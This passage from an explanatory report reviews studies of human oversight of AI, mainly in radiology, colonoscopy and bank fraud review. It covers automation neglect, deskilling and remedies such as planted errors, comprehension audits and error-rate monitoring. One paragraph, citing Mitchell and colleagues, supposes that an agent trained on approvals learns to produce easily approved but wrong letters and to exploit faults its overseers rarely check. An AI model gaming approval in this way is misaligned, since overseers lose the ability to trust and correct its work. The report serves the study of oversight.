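The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them significantly more accurate on average. Having the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%. Paying some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

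The average combines benefits and harms that cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but did harm when radiologists were already confident, and usually right, that the patient didn't have the condition.

A perfectly rational radiologist could never expect to do worse with more information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence. Their model works with odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4. In simplified form:

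new odds = radiologist's own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

The exponent *b* is 1 if the radiologist gives the AI's evidence its proper weight. If *b* is below 1, the radiologist gives it too little weight, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. The radiologist can also misjudge the strength of the evidence by forgetting that the AI analyzed the same X-ray. The researchers call this *signal dependence neglect*.

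Suppose 20% of similar patients have a certain condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that multiplies those odds by four, so her estimate rises to 50%. The AI detects the same shadow and also estimates 50%.

| How she treats the AI's prediction | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| As the same evidence she has already used | 50% |
| As separate evidence, with full weight (*b* = 1) | 80% |
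| As separate evidence, with too little weight (*b* = 0.5) | 67% |

The right answer is 50%, because there is still only one shadow. She counts that shadow twice if she treats the AI as an independent colleague. Giving the AI too little weight reduces her error here, though it wouldn't if the AI had noticed something she had missed.

Signal dependence neglect can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. An AI prediction of 30% looks like mild support for the condition because it is above the usual 20%. But if the AI usually gives 60% to patients who have the condition and look like this to her, 30% should make her *less* suspicious. This may help explain why uncertain predictions did harm.

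The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both mistakes. In theory, treating the AI's evidence as independent can make a radiologist worse off, but automation neglect alone can't, because she still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. A later experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found automation neglect.

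Automation neglect is compatible with the evidence of automation bias in mammography, because someone who gives an AI half the weight it deserves will still move towards its answer when that answer is wrong. The experiments also differed in what people saw. Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities, while the mammography experiments showed a suggested category or a mark on the image.

### One or the other

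Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should diagnose each patient: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They used the experiment's results to weigh each option's accuracy against the cost of the radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. CoDoC also assigns each case to either the AI or a clinician.

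This seriously challenges the usual advice that AI should assist doctors rather than replace them, but only while doctors keep making these mistakes. The researchers calculated that a radiologist with AI would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment. Training might help them do this, but a simple explanation is probably not enough, because radiologists treated the AI's predictions as separate evidence even though the instructions explained that it used only the X-ray.

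The result also depends on the AI and the task. The system came from research published in 2019, and the main results cover only two broad groups of conditions. MASAI's radiologists, by contrast, saw marks at particular places on the scan. They could look at those places again, whereas a probability alone gives a radiologist nothing to check. This may partly explain the different results, but neither study tested it.

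### Radiologists who disagree with AI less over time

An experiment that lasts a few sessions can't show how doctors' habits change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans from an American hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The AI moved scans with a suspected clot to the front of the queue and displayed an orange alert.

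In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported. In the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stayed about the same. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots, and others rejected almost none.

The drop from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. Which is more plausible depends on the AI's accuracy. In earlier research they cite, such systems detected an average of 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If this AI were no better than that and 15% of patients had a clot, almost half of its alerts would be false. A rejection rate of 12% would then be far too low, though it could be about right if the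 AI were much more accurate.

Later scans don't settle the question either. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't find, neither found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

In the study, patient deaths were roughly unchanged after the hospitals introduced the AI, while each radiologist's monthly number of these scans almost doubled. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers have not yet estimated causal effects, and other changes at the hospitals could have hidden a benefit or a harm.

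### Doctors with language models

Language models give doctors a different kind of help, because a doctor can describe a case and discuss it. In an early randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve scores, which were typically 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

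So the team showed neither augmentation nor synergy, even though the model alone was excellent at the task. This may be partly because the researchers wrote careful instructions for the model when it worked alone, while the doctors had no training in how to prompt it. The doctors may also have stuck to their first diagnosis, as doctors did in several of the seven clinical studies discussed earlier.

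Trials in 2025 had better results for the doctors:

- *Decisions about treatment.* Goh and colleagues ran a second trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients rather than what was wrong with them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as the model alone.
- *Doctors with training.* In a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, all the doctors first had 20 hours of training in AI. Those who then used a model scored about 71%, compared with 43% for those who didn't. The model alone scored about 11 points higher still. Since both groups had the training, the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.
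- *Order of judgement.* In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues had a model compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and explain where they differed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The model alone scored 90%.

The order made no significant difference in the last trial, but this is only weak evidence against making a reviewer commit first. The study had only 70 participants, and both versions included a written comparison that drew attention to disagreements.

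These later trials support augmentation but don't show synergy, because the model alone did at least as well as the doctors who used it. But the trials used written cases, which favour the model because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. A doctor in a clinic has to do that first. The models tested are also old now, and newer ones are probably harder for a team to beat, so these results are weak evidence of how much a doctor would add today.

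### Merging diagnoses

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) took lists of possible diagnoses that doctors had already given for written cases, had several language models separately produce lists for the same cases, and used a formula to merge the lists. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than groups of doctors alone or models alone.

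This is probably because people and models make different mistakes, which is also why mixed pairs succeeded at sorting distorted photographs. When the models missed the right diagnosis, doctors often had it on their lists. Nobody had to decide whom to trust, and no doctor changed a correct answer after reading a persuasive wrong one.

This is good evidence of synergy, but not of human oversight, because a formula made the final diagnosis. A hospital would also need several doctors for each case, which would be hard to justify for anything routine. Using several might make sense for a patient whose illness doctors have failed to diagnose for months.

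### What each design can show

The studies differ so much in what they compared that a simple count of successes and failures would mislead.

| Study | Did people do better with AI than without? | Did the team beat the AI alone? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Yes, even against two radiologists | Not tested | Cancers found and interval cancers |
| PRAIM | Yes, after statistical correction | Not tested | Cancers found and recalls |
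| AI-STREAM | Yes | Not tested | Cancers found and recalls |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without | Perhaps slightly | Cancers found |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No, on average | No, for most radiologists | Agreement with specialists on past X-rays |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Agreement with the AI, and deaths |
| First trial by Goh and colleagues | No significant difference | No | Scores on written cases |
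| Language-model trials of 2025 | Yes | No | Scores on written cases |
| Zöller and colleagues | Yes, when a formula merged the answers | Yes | Accuracy on written cases |

The studies with the best evidence about patients provide the least evidence about synergy, because testing the AI alone would require a group of patients whose scans no doctor reads. MASAI needed about 100,000 women in two groups to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, so a third group of the same size would require another 50,000.

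ScreenTrustCAD avoided this problem by having radiologists and AI read the same scans, which is cheaper and safer. But if a radiologist notices a cancer that the AI misses, the woman still gets treatment, so researchers never learn what would have happened to her if only the AI had read her scan.

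## What happens to the team when the AI gets worse

A team's average accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't show how well the team will do when the AI breaks. In the made-up example, Team B performed better in the ordinary month but worse when the data feed broke. Most experiments test an AI that is working normally, so they can't detect this kind of reversal.

### Lowering the AI's accuracy in steps

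Researchers can measure robustness by lowering the AI's accuracy in steps. At each step, they compare the team with the AI alone and with the person alone.

The correction rate c and the wrong-override rate f give a rough idea of what to expect. If the AI is right on a share a of cases, the team's accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The bank employee corrects half of the model's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions. Suppose she is right on 80% of payments when she works without the model.

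| AI alone | Team | Person alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 80% | The team beats the person but not the AI |
| 90% | 92% | 80% | The team beats both |
| 60% | 78% | 80% | The team beats the AI but not the person |
| 30% | 64% | 80% | The team beats the AI but not the person |
| 0% | 50% | 80% | The team beats the AI but not the person |

In the third row, the bank would make fewer mistakes if it switched the model off and let her decide alone, assuming she had the time. It would miss this if it compared the team only with the model, because her review adds 18 points. In this example, she does better alone than the team does whenever the model's accuracy is below about 64%.

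The table holds her two rates constant. An overseer who realised that the model was failing would reject more of its answers, and her correction rate would rise. How well a team holds up therefore depends a lot on whether anybody notices the failure.

### An AI for heart sounds that broke down

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, ran this kind of test on 48 physicians. Each physician listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier testing, but had edited its recommendations to get worse with every block of ten sounds. In the last block, the recommendations were always wrong, and the sound wave shown on screen came from a different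 recording, which gave the physicians another sign of a malfunction.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Their first answers also show how well physicians did without the AI.

| Block | AI alone | Physicians with the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% | Worse than the AI |
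| 2 | 60% | More than 60% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians unaided |
| 3 | 50% | More than 50% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians unaided |

The physicians kept about 72% of their original accuracy. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so their 58% accuracy there is also the rate at which they corrected it. Because there were only two possible answers, they could have got every sound right by always choosing the opposite of what the AI recommended.

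Unaided accuracy didn't change significantly from block to block, so the decline must have come mainly from the AI's advice rather than from the sounds themselves.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 did. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

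The early decline would have been hard for anyone to see. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time, nobody tells her the correct answers, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She would agree with the AI on about seven of ten cases when it is 90% accurate and on between five and six when it is 60% accurate. But even with the better AI, she would agree on six or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. In the last block, she would disagree with the AI on eight cases out of ten, so it is more surprising that so few physicians noticed the decline by then.

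Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians who disagreed with an AI they believed to be 96% accurate doubted themselves rather than the AI. Physicians who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's did become less confident in their first answers as the experiment went on, although these answers were no less accurate. The researchers call their interpretation exploratory, and it needs a separate test.

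The study tested one skill in a laboratory, where participants had no patient to examine or other test results to consult. It was small, and 18 of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience didn't affect the results. The AI also collapsed within 40 cases, always in the same order. A real fault might be harder to notice if it developed more slowly, or easier to notice if colleagues could compare notes. The last block had mismatched pictures, so it's impossible to say how much of that block's result came from the AI's wrong answers alone.

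### Cases unlike the training data

An AI can also get worse simply because the cases change. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that most experiments had given the AI an unfair advantage by testing it on the same sort of cases it was trained on, and that people might contribute more on cases unfamiliar to the AI.

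The study used three datasets. Two covered criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The third contained online biographies, and the task was to guess each person's profession. The researchers trained the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and on longer biographies. Online participants then each judged, with the AI's help, ten cases like those it was trained on and ten unlike them. The AI's accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on younger defendants than on older ones, and about seven points lower on short biographies than on long ones.

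People with the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three sets, but they did slightly better than it in some comparisons on unfamiliar defendants. They were also less likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants than about familiar ones, as good overseers should be.

This is weaker support for human oversight than it seems, because part of the improvement came from the AI getting worse and so becoming easier to beat. In one set, the AI was right for 68% of familiar defendants and people alone were right for 61%. If the AI's accuracy fell to about 58% on unfamiliar defendants, a team could beat it and still do no better than people alone. The researchers also chose the age limits, the minimum length and the sample of cases to make the AI's decline as large as possible.

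The biographies gave the opposite result on trust, as people agreed with the AI more on the short ones, where it was less accurate. Perhaps short biographies also give people less information to judge by. If so, people are more useful on unfamiliar cases only when they have a better basis than the AI for judging them.

Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. These participants found the AI more useful, but they were no more accurate, and they paid more attention to age and race.

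### Do people lose the skill to take over?

The graded test compares the team with a person working alone, and people may get worse at working alone once they are used to an AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The date of each examination then determined whether the AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the AI was introduced with roughly three months afterwards.

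| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

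The fall in detection could have other explanations. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself, and that the study didn't measure other changes in how the centres worked. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

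A loss of skill also does not easily explain the last row of the table. Earlier randomised trials found that AI raises detection by about eight points on average, yet here doctors with the AI found adenomas no more often than they had before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already come to depend on AI. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time, since either would lower both later detection rates.

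Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They might have changed their habits instead, for example by searching less actively while they waited for a mark to appear. The harm to a patient whose adenoma is missed is the same either way, but a change in habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A larger study in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

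| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

This is better evidence than the Polish study, because Pedersen and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors after removing the AI completely. But by our calculation from their confidence interval, the experienced doctors' rate could still have fallen by as much as five points. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. And the Norwegian measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, while the Polish one included adenomas of any size.

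People who learn a job with AI may be affected differently, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code afterwards, and weren't significantly faster on average. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, though this was a retrospective study of only six doctors. The results may differ because an AI that points out a growth can teach a beginner what to look for, while an AI that writes the code can leave the beginner with nothing to practise.

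### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who hands a task to an agent gets less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and working through problems, which are the skills needed to judge the agent's work. New staff may never develop these skills, and experts can rely on an agent too much when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses one to write code in an unfamiliar language.

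They also describe how training could make this worse. Suppose the company that makes the bank's letter-writing agent trains the next version on employees' approvals, counting every approved letter as a success. Tired employees approve letters that look fluent and confident, so the next version learns to write letters that are easy to approve, whether or not the interest rate is right. Employees then have even less reason to read them closely. An agent might also learn which faults its overseers rarely check for. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, because the training treats approval as proof of quality.

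The argument is plausible, but much of it is still a prediction. The evidence on lost abilities comes largely from people's own reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a deployed agent.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a long plan that the user has to follow and authorise as it unfolds. This difference could make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people would fail to adapt. The Norwegian doctors' results give some support to the view that people will adapt, although watching for marks on a screen is much simpler than following an agent's plan.

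Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, and others have added to it. Few of them have good evidence behind them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the analyst decides about a payment before she sees "block, 92%", the model can't influence her first judgement. Psychologists call this kind of measure *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think a case through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected the same for their physicians but found no overall benefit. When the AI was always wrong, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first.

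That doesn't show that judging first is harmful. The pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but each group had only 24 people. For the last block alone, we calculate a 95% range from 27 points worse to 2 points better. The trial in which a language model compared its diagnosis with the doctor's also found no significant effect of order.

Both studies can be right. Cognitive forcing may stop people from accepting an answer without thinking, but it can't make them stick to their own answer once a supposedly excellent AI contradicts it. In that case the bank also needs a rule for disagreements, such as phoning the customer or asking a second analyst.

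The analyst's own judgement, made before she sees the model's answer, is useful even if it doesn't improve the final decision, because the bank needs records of such judgements to learn when to trust her over the model. Making them also gives her practice, although nobody has shown that this preserves her skill. The main drawback is that the work takes longer, since she can no longer start from the model's answer.

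### Planting errors

Some airports test their baggage screeners by inserting the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing the people who oversee AI agents in the same way, using planted errors they call *canaries*. If an overseer misses the errors, the organisation can give them a break, a different task or more training.

Planted errors clearly work as a measurement, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed. They may also keep people alert, but that is less certain. They make errors more common, which should help if people stop looking because they rarely find any. If the bank's model is wrong on one payment in 100 and the bank plants another wrong decision in every 100, the analyst has twice as many errors to find.

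Measuring one overseer's catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If she catches 10 of 20, her true rate could be from about 30% to 70%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range is about 40% to 60%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Some kinds are much easier to catch than others, as they were for the programmers who oversaw a coding agent, so a bank could get almost any score by choosing which errors to plant. The test should also include correct decisions, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

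The bank also has to make sure planted errors never take effect. This is easy when every decision waits for approval, but harder when the system acts by itself. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff rather than support them. An analyst who fears for her job may learn to recognize planted errors instead of real ones.

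### Practising without the AI

If people lose skills they don't use, regular work without the AI should help. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods without AI and track performance with and without it separately. They argue that doctors who pay less attention to a task that AI does well may be using that attention elsewhere, for instance to inspect parts of the bowel that are hard to see. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the AI fails or gives misleading results.

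The Polish results give little reason to expect much from such practice. The doctors there already did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period without the AI. If the decline was a real loss of skill, doing almost half of their work unaided didn't prevent it, and if the decline had some other cause, the study gives no reason to prescribe the practice. Ordinary work may be poor practice, though, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out.

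Working without the AI also makes results worse if the AI helps. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 40% of colonoscopies with the AI and 32% before they had it, so some of their patients would do worse on a practice day. Van de Sande and colleagues allow for simulation instead. The bank could give its analysts old payments whose outcomes it knows, so they could learn from their mistakes without harming customers.

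### Checking that people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing overseers' understanding directly. They are concerned about the research that AI companies increasingly hand to their own models. They note that Anthropic counts its model Claude as leading a task when Claude does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises and approves the output. A person can supervise and approve the output without understanding it.

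In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose an important piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible must then explain it without help from AI. No single person has to understand all of it, as long as somebody understands each important part. If they fail the audit, they must stop the work and any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

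The proposal has the advantage of attaching a consequence to poor understanding, whereas a company can always claim that somebody reviewed the code. No one has tried it yet. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit might make people more careful. Their own data show that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code, which suggests less attention but doesn't measure understanding.

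People can also understand a system and still miss its errors. An analyst who can explain exactly how the fraud model works could still approve a wrong block at the end of a long shift. A comprehension check can identify people who are unable to oversee a system, but passing it doesn't show that someone will do so reliably. It can therefore supplement planted errors, which test what people catch, but not replace them.

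### Monitoring the AI's error rate

All of these measures are meant to improve the overseer. An organisation can also monitor the AI itself, so that no single reviewer has to notice that it is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to do this than a physician who treats patients under time pressure.

Sánchez describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals used without such monitoring to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers finally tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without anyone recognising how poor it was. Each saw one patient at a time, which isn't enough to judge a model's accuracy.

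A decline is much easier to see when reviewers pool their cases. Suppose again that reviewers are right 80% of the time, judge before they see the model's answer and make independent errors. If the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, their agreement with it falls from 74% to 56%. Ten cases would be too few to be sure of that drop. Over 100 cases, they would agree with the model on about 56 instead of 74, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce. The bank's four analysts together check 30 payments an hour, so they could detect the decline in three to four hours by counting how often they agree with the model.

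The count works only if the analysts judge each payment before they see the model's answer. If they copy that answer, agreement stays high even when the model fails. A drop in agreement also doesn't show that the model has got worse, since the analysts may be tired or the payments may be harder than usual. To find out whether the model or the analysts were right, the bank would have to phone customers about a sample of the disagreements.

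Confirmed outcomes are better evidence than agreement, but they come late, since a customer may take weeks to report a fraud. The bank can get a faster warning by comparing the model's input data with last month's. That would catch a broken data feed within minutes, before anyone had reviewed a payment. It wouldn't catch criminals who had learned to make their payments look ordinary, because the data would look ordinary too.

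Monitoring also can't replace the review of individual cases. A model that is right 99% of the time can still make a terrible mistake while its error rate looks normal. The sepsis model shows why organisations need to measure how well an AI works in use, but it doesn't show that they will act on the result. The bank should decide in advance what error rate would make it switch the model off, and check whether it has enough analysts to manage without it.
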